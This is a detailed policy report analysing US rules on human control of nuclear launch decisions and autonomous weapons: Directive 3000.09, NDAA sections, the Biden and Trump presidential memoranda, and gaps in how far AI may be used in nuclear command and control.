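# US rules on autonomous nuclear launch and autonomous lethal weapons: scope, gaps and enforcement

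## The rules and the terms they use

United States policy on machines that could use force by themselves rests mainly on two rules. The nuclear rule is a declared policy that a human being will stay "in the loop" when a president decides to use nuclear weapons and when the military carries out that decision. The weapons rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which dates from 2012 and covers weapons that can find or attack targets with little human involvement. (The department, or Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, so recent official documents refer to a Secretary of War.)

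Many people believe that the United States bans computers from launching nuclear weapons and bans weapons that kill without a human order, and officials have added to that impression. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions.

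The directive does not ban such weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Instead, the directive requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

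The public record does not settle whether the United States has any such weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have neither confirmed nor denied a programme. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

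Congress has put the nuclear rule into law only as a statement of policy, although it sounds more like a ban. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought the same prohibition in 2023, which they would have had little reason to do if the law already contained one.

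### How strongly each kind of rule binds

The documents in this field take several legal forms, and the form determines who must obey a text and who can change it.

A statute is an act that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes again over a veto. It binds the administration, and only another statute can repeal it. Most military legislation travels in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, and the Congressional Research Service lists three recent provisions that bear on Directive 3000.09:

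- Section 251 of the act for fiscal 2024 obliges the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it.
- Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through the end of 2029.
- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice to Congress of any waiver under the directive.

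These are firm duties, but they are duties to inform. None of them stops the Pentagon from building or using a weapon.

A statute can also contain text that imposes no duty. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act begins "It is the policy of the United States" and states that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. To create a duty, drafters ordinarily write "shall". A statement of policy can guide officials and help a court interpret other parts of the same act, but it does not generally create a duty that a court could enforce. Even so, a new president cannot delete it. A "sense of Congress" provision is weaker still, because it records the legislature's opinion without declaring a national policy.

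A presidential memorandum is an order from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it within the limits of statute, but the same president or a later one can withdraw it at any time without a vote. President Biden signed NSM-25, his memorandum on AI in national security, in October 2024. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* says that it stressed the protection of human rights, civil liberties and privacy. President Trump replaced it in June 2026 with NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in one sentence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the Biden memorandum as outdated and a burden on the adoption of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ends with a standard clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government,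 so a citizen or contractor who thinks an agency has ignored the memorandum cannot sue under it.

A Pentagon directive, an internal order to the armed services and the department's other offices, works in a similar way one level down. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the secretary or deputy secretary can amend or cancel it without a vote in Congress. The president can also order a rewrite, as Trump did in NSPM-11. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, its own news service reported that the core remained the same (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise found more clarification than substantial change.

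The weakest form is the published statement of posture, in which an administration tells allies, adversaries and the public what its policy is. The nuclear rule began in documents of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces it through these texts:

- a joint paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in August 2022 to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)
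- the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022
- the Trump administration's national report for the next NPT review conference, in May 2026.

Such statements create no legal duty at home, and an administration can drop one by publishing a different statement. They still carry political weight. Two presidents of different parties have made the commitment, and in November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who abandoned the position would have to explain the change to other governments.

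The rules with the strictest legal form impose only reporting duties. The limits on what machines may do are in a non-binding policy statement and in documents that the executive branch can rewrite on its own.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" in these debates is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack, from finding a possible target to choosing and striking it. The three phrases describe where a person stands relative to it.

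A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until a person has acted. The Arms Control Association cites a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, under which the system requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human is *on the loop* if the system can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the system needs no further human action once someone has switched it on, and nobody has to be able to intervene.

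In practice, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack unless the person approves, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless the person intervenes. On-the-loop supervision is therefore limited by the time and information the supervisor has, and a fast engagement may leave little of either. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee careful thought, since a person who approves a target after two seconds is as much in the loop as one who studies it for an hour.

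The phrase also means different things in the two rules. For an ordinary weapon, it concerns an operator's choice of a particular target. In the nuclear documents, it concerns a president's decision and the actions that inform it and carry it out, a much longer process involving many people. The Arms Control Association notes that there are no agreed definitions or guidelines for how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations, so the phrase leaves much undefined.

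### The directive's three categories

Directive 3000.09 uses its own terms, which roughly match the terms for a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". It classifies weapon systems by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how advanced the technology is.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. This corresponds to having a human in the loop. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* has a person on the loop, who can monitor an engagement and halt it, but it still counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous.

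A robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate all three. If the owner marks one stain on a map and the machine drives there and cleans it, the machine is semi-autonomous, because it steers itself but the owner chose the target. If the owner lets it roam and clean whatever dirt it detects, but sits in the room ready to press stop, it has operator-supervised autonomy. If the owner leaves for work while it roams, it is autonomous with nobody on the loop.

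The Congressional Research Service gives certain "fire and forget" missiles as its example of semi-autonomous weapons. A person identifies the target, and the missile then guides itself there. Some other weapons are harder to classify. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar emitters, and Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

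A weapon's category depends on more than its hardware. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still decide whether to engage each potential target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in that use. According to Just Security, this restriction comes from system design and standard operating procedure, so a change in either could move the drone into another category.

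Outsiders can rarely see such settings, which leads to disputes over whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes.

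The directive's central requirement is that all the weapons it covers, whatever their category and including fully autonomous ones, must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who studies an area, decides that an autonomous weapon can lawfully operate there and sends it out has exercised judgment, even if nobody approves the individual target.

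The Pentagon official's remark that a human is always in the loop is defensible if it means only that a person decides to use the weapon and is responsible for the result. But the remark is wrong under the 2012 definition, because the directive expressly provides for weapons that select their own targets.

### The instruments and their status

Two entries in the table below were still unsettled in late 2026. In the White House memorandum NSPM-11, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That period ended in early September, but no new version has been publicly reported, so the January 2023 text is the latest one known. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules that now apply may not be public.

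The other is the NDAA for fiscal 2027, the bill that contains the Senate committee's proposed nuclear prohibition and would also write the directive's review process into law. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats had blocked the Senate's (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House text with the Senate committee's draft. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's November summary of the separate defence funding bill, cites the NDAA by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. There is no public report that the NDAA has become law.

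| Instrument | Date | Issuer | Subject | Legal force | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Nov 2012; reissued Jan 2023 | Department of Defense | Autonomy in weapons | Binds the department | In force; update overdue, none publicly reported |
| Joint NPT paper | Aug 2022 | US, UK, France | Human control of nuclear use | Political commitment | US position restated May 2026 |
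| Nuclear Posture Review | Oct 2022 | Biden administration | Human in the nuclear loop | Policy statement | Earlier administration's text; position restated May 2026 |
| NDAA 2024, Section 251 | Dec 2023 | Congress | Notice of changes to the directive | Binding statute | In force |
| NSM-25 | Oct 2024 | President Biden | AI in national security | Bound agencies | Rescinded June 2026 |
| NDAA 2025, Section 1638 | Dec 2024 | Congress | AI and nuclear decisions | Statement of policy in statute | In force |
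| NDAA 2025, Section 1066 | Dec 2024 | Congress | Yearly report on autonomous weapons | Binding statute | In force through 2029 |
| NDAA 2026, Section 1061 | Dec 2025 | Congress | Notice of waivers | Binding statute | In force |
| NPT national report | May 2026 | Trump administration | Human in the nuclear loop | Policy statement | Current position |
| NSPM-11 | June 2026 | President Trump | AI in national security | Binds agencies | In force |
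| NDAA 2027 | June–July 2026 | Congress | Nuclear launch ban; weapons review (Senate draft) | None unless enacted | Bill; no enactment reported |

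## What US policy requires of humans in a nuclear launch

No single document contains the nuclear rule. The executive branch and Congress have stated it at least seven times since 2022, and the versions differ on which parts of a launch require a human and how firm the requirement is. Comparing them requires some knowledge of how a launch would proceed, because each version covers only some of the steps.

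### From warning to launch

The president alone can order the use of US nuclear weapons. Advisers can argue against an order but cannot veto it, although officers must refuse one that is clearly unlawful.

People make many of the decisions in advance. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the president approves the guidance for using nuclear weapons, and the Secretary of Defense reviews and approves all the plans. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, advises on the plans, and lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict. In a crisis, the president would mostly choose among these plans.

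If the crisis began with an incoming attack, the steps would run roughly as follows:

1. Warning: satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars then track the missile. Officers at warning centres judge whether the signals show a real attack.
2. Consultation: senior officers brief the president, probably over a secure line, and set out the options. A military aide who stays near the president carries a summary of them in a briefcase.
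3. Decision and authentication: the president chooses an option and reads out a code from a card. The code proves to the Pentagon's command centre that the order comes from the president. It is no test of whether the order is wise.
4. Transmission: the command centre, or US Strategic Command, sends a short encoded order to the crews.
5. Execution: the crews compare the order with codes that they already hold, and at least two people must act together to launch.
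6. Termination: the president can order a halt. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

A president could order a nuclear launch without a warning of incoming missiles. The Biden administration considered and rejected a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. A president using them first would rely on intelligence about a wider war rather than alarms from missile sensors, so the steps that inform a launch decision vary with the crisis.

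The main reason anyone might want to automate part of a nuclear launch is to save time. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine would take less. A president who wanted to launch before it landed might have only minutes to decide. In 2022, the Department of Defense played down this pressure, arguing that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. It kept the ability to launch during an attack but did not rely on it, because US forces could absorb a first strike and still respond. If the department is right, the military has little need to give up human checks to launch faster.

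A rule can require human involvement before the president's decision, in the decision itself, or in the steps that carry it out. All the US texts assume that a president decides, and they differ mostly in what they require before and after that decision.

### The texts side by side

The table compares six versions. The only one not introduced earlier is the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a set of rules for agencies that the Biden administration published with its memorandum NSM-25.

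| Text | Key words | Steps covered | Strength | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK-French paper, Aug 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Before and after the decision | "will maintain" | The three governments, politically |
| Nuclear Posture Review, Oct 2022 | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Before and after the decision | "will maintain", "in all cases" | Nobody by law; stated policy of the Biden administration |
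| Framework under NSM-25, Oct 2024 | no use of AI meant to remove a human "in the loop" for "actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Before and after the decision | "prohibited" | National security agencies, until June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, Nov 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision | "affirmed the need" | The two governments, politically |
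| Section 1638, Dec 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | After the decision, including checks on orders | "should not compromise" | No named official; national policy in statute |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Before and after the decision | "retain", "in all cases" | The Trump administration, politically |

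None of these provisions uses the word "must". The framework came closest because it prohibited something outright, but it is the one President Trump has rescinded.

### What the 2022 wording covers

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association. That recommendation covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the Biden administration made a broader commitment, first jointly with its allies and then by itself.

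*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper from France, the United Kingdom and the United States dated 29 July 2022, lists the joint promise among several measures that the coming NPT conference might endorse. The list also includes commitments to maintain procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do, and to keep the weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. The conference ended without an agreed document, so the promise remained the three governments' own. They repeated its wording in 2024, when they endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit on military AI in South Korea.

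The word "informing" extends the promise to the steps before the president decides. The most natural reading is that a person must assess what the machines produce before it shapes the president's choice. It cannot mean that people must do the sensing, because satellites already detect launches automatically. The wording does not specify who must make the assessment, how long they have, or whether they can see the underlying data. Whether AI tools for warning and planning comply therefore depends on arrangements that nobody has published.

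"Executing" covers the steps from the president's order to the launch, but the published policy contains no test for which of these steps are "critical". The word must mean something narrower than "necessary". An encoded order may pass through several relay stations on its way to a submarine, and each relay is necessary, but nobody expects a person to approve every one.

The phrase "in the loop", which the Pentagon used in its October 2022 review, is also hard to apply to a nuclear launch, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition was written for operators who select targets. A nuclear crew does not choose its targets, and an officer at a warning centre does not engage any. At most steps of a launch, the phrase must therefore mean something looser, perhaps only that a person has to act before the process can continue. The joint paper's "control and involvement" does not depend on selecting targets,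 but "involvement" alone would be a weak requirement, since someone who merely watches a screen is involved.

Neither of the 2022 promises mentions AI. In the posture review, the promise comes at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorised launch, after assurances about layers of control and missiles that are not on "hair trigger" alert. The promise therefore covers any kind of automation, from a language model to a simple timer that fires missiles unless somebody resets it.

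The requirement has little legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) records that the Pentagon released the unclassified review on 27 October 2022, in the same document as its defence strategy and missile defence review. Warning officers and launch crews instead follow detailed procedures that are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot check whether those procedures include the requirement.

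### The prohibition of October 2024

The framework turned the promise into an instruction. NSM-25 had called for the framework as a subsidiary document, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, and the first version came out the same day as the memorandum. It sorted uses of AI into prohibited uses, "high impact" uses, and uses that affected federal employees. The last item on the prohibited list was removing the human from the nuclear loop.

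The instruction applied to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads. It covered both existing and new AI systems. The framework's waiver procedure was in the part on managing the risks of permitted uses, not in the part on prohibitions.

The main weakness was the list's opening phrase, which barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do the things listed. If an agency installed software to speed up the assessment of warnings, and the officers on duty came to forward its conclusions without checking them, human review would have become a formality. The agency could still truthfully say that it had never meant to remove anyone. A broader sentence just above the list forbade uses of AI that posed "unacceptable levels of risk", whatever their purpose. An official who objected to the warning software could have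 cited that sentence, but would have had to persuade colleagues that the risk was unacceptable.

The framework differs from the posture review in two smaller ways. The White House omitted "all" from the Pentagon's phrase "all actions critical to", which probably changed nothing. It also limited the rule to AI, so the rule might not have covered the timer in the earlier example.

PBS's *New AI rules for national security agencies balance tech's promise* simplified the rule to a ban on any system that would automate the deployment of nuclear weapons. It left out that the framework also covered the steps before the decision, and that the test of intent weakened the rule. The framework, like the later NSPM-11, gave outsiders no right to enforce it, and officials on a National Security Council committee could amend it without going to Congress.

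### How Congress arrived at Section 1638

Some members of Congress wanted a rule that an administration could not withdraw. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.

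The sponsors chose to restrict spending because that is where Congress has the most control. Officials may not lawfully spend money on anything Congress has barred them from funding. No funding law could physically stop a launch during a crisis, but the ban would have had its effect years earlier, when the Pentagon sought money for a system it could never lawfully use.

The bill did not become law. Lieu also sought to require human control through an amendment to that year's defence policy bill. The amendment drew support from both parties, according to Kasperowicz's Fox News story *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*. Senior military leaders were already saying that they followed the principle, which weakened the argument that a law was urgent but also meant that one would have required little change from the military.

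A second attempt came in 2024, with Section 1627 of the House's defence policy bill, H.R. 8070. Two advocacy groups describe this section differently. The Friends Committee on National Legislation (FCNL), a Quaker lobbying organisation, supported it and described it as a funding ban much like the 2023 bill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2024) describes it as a declaration that US policy is to keep a "human in the loop" for critical decisions on nuclear weapons. The *Summary* covers the bill as it left committee in June, while FCNL was writing in December about what the full House had approved. A change on the House floor could explain the difference, but neither group mentions one.

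House and Senate negotiators then replaced Section 1627 with Section 1638, which became law that December. How much the House lost depends on which account of Section 1627 is right. If it was a funding ban, Congress gave up a limit that would have bound officials directly and accepted a statement that does not bind them. If it was already a declaration of policy, Congress lost less, replacing the phrase "human in the loop" and a reference to critical decisions with wording about the execution of orders. FCNL, which had wanted the stronger version, still called the compromise a step in the right direction.

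The final text is as much an endorsement of AI as a warning about it. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, first gave its opinion that AI could help to protect strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and improve the modelling of nuclear warheads. It added that such uses called for particular care. Only then did it declare the national policy, which is that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three places where that could happen:

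- the working of the weapons themselves
- the checks that a message really comes from the command authorities
- the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision

The second of these, which covers authentication and transmission, has no counterpart in the 2022 promises. It would apply, for example, if AI made orders easier to forge or if the military relied on faulty AI to check them.

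The statute's phrase "positive human actions" is more exact than the other five texts on one point, because it requires a person to act and not merely fail to prevent a launch. A system that launched after the president's order unless an officer pressed "stop" would not meet this standard, since the human would be on the loop and not in it. But the statute does not specify how many actions a launch needs or at which steps, and it does not cover the human role in informing the president. The broader rule appears only in documents that any administration can replace, which makes it less durable than the statute.

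In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section and helped draft it, announced that the law "ensures" human control over the final authorisation. The section does not ensure this, because it is only a statement of policy, with no penalty, funding limit or reporting requirement. Encode's claims that it is the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems and that it permits AI in early warning are better supported. Supporters of an outright ban tried again in June 2026 with a Senate draft, which Bloomberg Law described in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

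### The statement with China

The November 2024 statement by President Biden and President Xi Jinping is the narrowest of the six because it covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments could still claim to have kept their word if software assembled all the information the president sees and then carried out the president's orders. The statement is valuable because it is the only text in the table that a rival nuclear power joined.

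Two years later, the statement has had little visible effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with it. The United States has also proposed other measures for the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, including advance notice of missile launches and better crisis communication, but the five have not agreed on them. China reportedly gave Washington little warning before it tested a submarine-launched missile in July 2026.

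Trump met Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia in Shenzhen on the day of that update. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reported that their joint declaration reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists four subjects of the declaration: reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, immunity from international courts, and the undesirability of nuclear war. It does not list human control over nuclear weapons. Neither Trump nor Xi has withdrawn the 2024 commitment, but they passed up an obvious chance to repeat it with Russia.

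### Whether the 2026 wording is narrower

The Trump administration made its own commitment in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. The report, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, commits the United States to "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'", both when officials inform a president's decision to start or end nuclear use and when they carry it out.

Under the 2022 posture review, a human was to be in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. The 2026 wording is close to this but omits the quoted phrase.

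The change can be read as a retreat. The older wording applied to each critical action separately, so an officer who learned of a plan to automate the authentication of orders could object that a human had to be involved in that step. Under the newer wording, the Pentagon could answer that people still took part in executing the decision at another point, such as the final launch. "In all cases" does not close this gap, because it most naturally means every occasion when a president might use nuclear weapons, not every step on each occasion.

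The opposite reading is also possible, that omitting "critical" broadens the commitment. The word allowed officials to exempt any action they classed as routine. Without it, the commitment covers informing and executing as a whole.

The circumstances favour a third explanation, that the drafters were being brief. The administration announced no change of policy, and the Arms Control Association, which follows these texts closely, treats the report as a reaffirmation. The new version still covers the steps before the decision as well as those after it. A government trying to make room for automation would have had reason to drop that wording. The new version also uses "initiate or terminate", as the Biden framework did, where the posture review had "initiate and terminate". The "or" makes it plainer that a decision to stop needs a human as much as a decision to start.

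The 2026 wording is less precise than the older phrase, though on balance it does not show that the United States has narrowed its commitment. The lost precision could matter in a dispute over a single automated step, because critics can no longer cite the older phrase as current policy.

### What the rescission of NSM-25 removed

Weeks after that report, Trump signed NSPM-11, which withdrew NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The order does not mention the framework, but the phrase very likely covers it, because the Biden White House issued the framework expressly to fulfil a section of NSM-25.

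That also ended the nuclear prohibition, the only published text that instructed agencies not to use AI to take the human out of the nuclear loop. Section 1638 and the May 2026 report still contain the principle, but neither gives any official an order. The prohibition seems to have ended because it was part of a larger document that the administration disliked for other reasons. Nothing public suggests that the administration was targeting the prohibition itself, and it had just repeated the principle to the NPT conference.

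The rescission also removed a less obvious protection. The framework counted AI as "high impact" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks to national security. Software that helped a president judge whether missiles were coming would very probably have qualified. Agencies had to test high-impact systems in realistic conditions, train operators in their limits, and guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Where practicable, reviewers who had not helped develop a system also had to evaluate it. These duties addressed the real danger in the warning stage more directly than the prohibition did, because they applied even when nobody intended to remove a human.

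NSPM-11 replaces part of this. The Trump White House requires AI for national security to be reliable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which describes a person "on the loop." A system could meet that definition without waiting for anyone's approval, so the new standard is weaker on this point than both "in the loop" and the "positive human actions" of Section 1638. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

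However, two of the documents that the order requires within 90 days could restore the prohibition. One is a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, although nothing in the order requires that policy to cover nuclear weapons. The other is a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". The annex is not in itself a sign of change, since NSM-25 (*Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*) also had one. The public record therefore does not show whether agencies are under a secret order to keep a human in the nuclear loop.

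## Nuclear uses of AI that the policy leaves open

No public US rule bans the use of AI in nuclear targeting, the choice of what to strike, with which weapons and in what order. The rules require a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons and in the steps around it, but software can propose targets to a person without removing that person. The framework that President Trump rescinded would not have stopped such software either, because it prohibited only uses of AI meant to remove the human. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting in June 2026, but the Senate committee left it out of its draft, according to the Arms Control Association. That draft covers only the decision to launch or detonate a weapon.

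Unless a classified rule forbids it, AI may do much of the work that leads up to a launch decision and follows from it.

### What Strategic Command says it wants

US Strategic Command, which plans nuclear operations and would direct them, has said in general terms that it wants AI for this surrounding work. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told senators in his *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (2025) that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said AI would remain subordinate to human authority, and repeated the 2022 promise of a human in the loop almost word for word. His most specific example was cybersecurity, where AI could help staff notice and respond to intrusions into nuclear command networks. He also said there was still a gap to bridge before the nuclear systems could adopt AI, which suggests that most of the adoption was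 still to come in March 2025.

Cotton had been blunter at a conference in 2024, where he said, "We must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*). The Washington Times (2024) reported that he said the command had no plans for an automated launch system like the one in the film *WarGames*.

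In June 2026 his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told DefenseScoop (2026) that his staff increasingly used AI to speed up planning for routing and asset management. Those tasks are not nuclear targeting, and the command has other missions, including global surveillance. Correll has also argued that the United States must protect the integrity of the information behind its operational decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. That concern applies particularly to AI, because corrupted data can mislead software without any sign that something is wrong.

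These statements rule out letting a machine make the decision, but they do not prohibit using AI for any function before or after it, provided that a human stays involved.

### The functions one by one

Cotton's statement divides nuclear command and control into three parts. "Detect" covers sensors, intelligence and warning. "Decide" covers the systems that give the president and advisers time and information to weigh their options. "Direct" covers the links that carry an order to the forces. The table applies the published policy to six functions across these parts, and its third column shows what the policy rules out. Most of that policy has no legal force.

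| Function | What the policy permits | What it rules out | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning (Detect) | Software that detects, tracks and classifies possible launches | A warning process with no human in it | How long and how independently a person must check |
| Intelligence fusion (Detect) | Merging satellite, radar and other data into one picture | Nothing specific | Whether that person must be able to see the separate sources |
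| Target selection and strike planning (Decide) | Software that finds and ranks targets or drafts strike options | Nothing specific, if people approve the plans | Whether approving a finished plan is enough |
| Advice to the president (Decide) | AI summaries, forecasts and recommendations | Software that takes the decision | How much of the briefing may come from AI, and whether anyone must say so |
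| Message handling (Direct) | Routing, fault detection and protection against intrusion | AI that weakens the checks on orders, or replaces positive human action | Which steps between the president and the crew need a person |
| Guidance after launch (Direct) | Automatic flight to an assigned target | Nothing specific | Whether a weapon may change its target in flight |

Early warning has depended on machines since the Cold War. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Existing early-warning systems are semi-automated, as *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out, and newer AI could change how they process, verify and present sensor data. The Pentagon is already looking for AI that can identify missile and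 space threats amid the confusion of missile defence, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). Missile defence is a separate mission from early warning, but it uses many of the same satellites and radars.

Fusion goes further by combining reports that officers might otherwise read separately. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces this to the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joining command and control across the armed services. AI is central to the strategy's "make sense" part, in which software organises and analyses incoming data for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control with the rest. Guerra (2024) warns in *Modernizing Arms Control* that this integration could blur the line between conventional and nuclear operations, so that one side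 might mistake a conventional strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

Strike planning also uses software already. A U.S. Air Force budget document for fiscal 2018 describes modernising a system that Strategic Command uses to develop nuclear and conventional attack options. According to the document, planning had become harder because there were fewer weapons, accuracy requirements were stricter and targets were changing. Part of the task is to match a limited number of warheads to a list of targets, each with a required level of damage, so that the warheads arrive in a workable order. Ordinary software can search the combinations without machine learning. AI would matter more if it also decided what went on the target list, for instance by picking out mobile missile launchers in satellite images.

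Lawyers and senior officials have months to review strike plans in peacetime but much less time in a crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) treats adaptive targeting as one of the main subsystems of nuclear command, alongside warning and decision support. If software redrafted a strike option during a crisis, a person could still approve it but might not have time to ask why one target had replaced another.

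Advice to the president is the nuclear use of AI that the policy covers least. Software that recommended a launch would comply as long as the president could refuse, and so would software that left an option off the president's list of choices.

Officials have spoken more openly about using AI to handle messages. According to The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials think AI could help orders arrive quickly and securely. They said humans would always be in the loop "or at least on" it, which is a looser standard than either the declared policy or Section 1638 sets.

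People already play no part in guiding a missile after launch. A ballistic missile steers itself to its assigned target, so better navigation software would not change anyone's role. But if a cruise missile could search for a different target after launch, no person would have chosen what it hit.

### In the loop in name only

A president learns of incoming missiles through a briefing. If software determines which signals count as missiles, how much confidence to assign them and which responses to list, it settles much of the decision before the president makes it. The president still has a real choice, but within limits that no human set. This is the central objection to relying on a human in the loop, and the published rule does not address it.

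*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders who fail to recognise the limits of AI may rely on it too heavily, including in crises, and that adversaries may find ways to manipulate it. Such over-reliance, known as automation bias, is well known from other settings. The Arms Control Association notes that expert research has identified further risks that human-in-the-loop commitments do not fully address. As of July 2026, it found no active discussions between the major nuclear powers on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes a growing international consensus, but it concerns the authorisation and execution of a launch, not the information that comes before.

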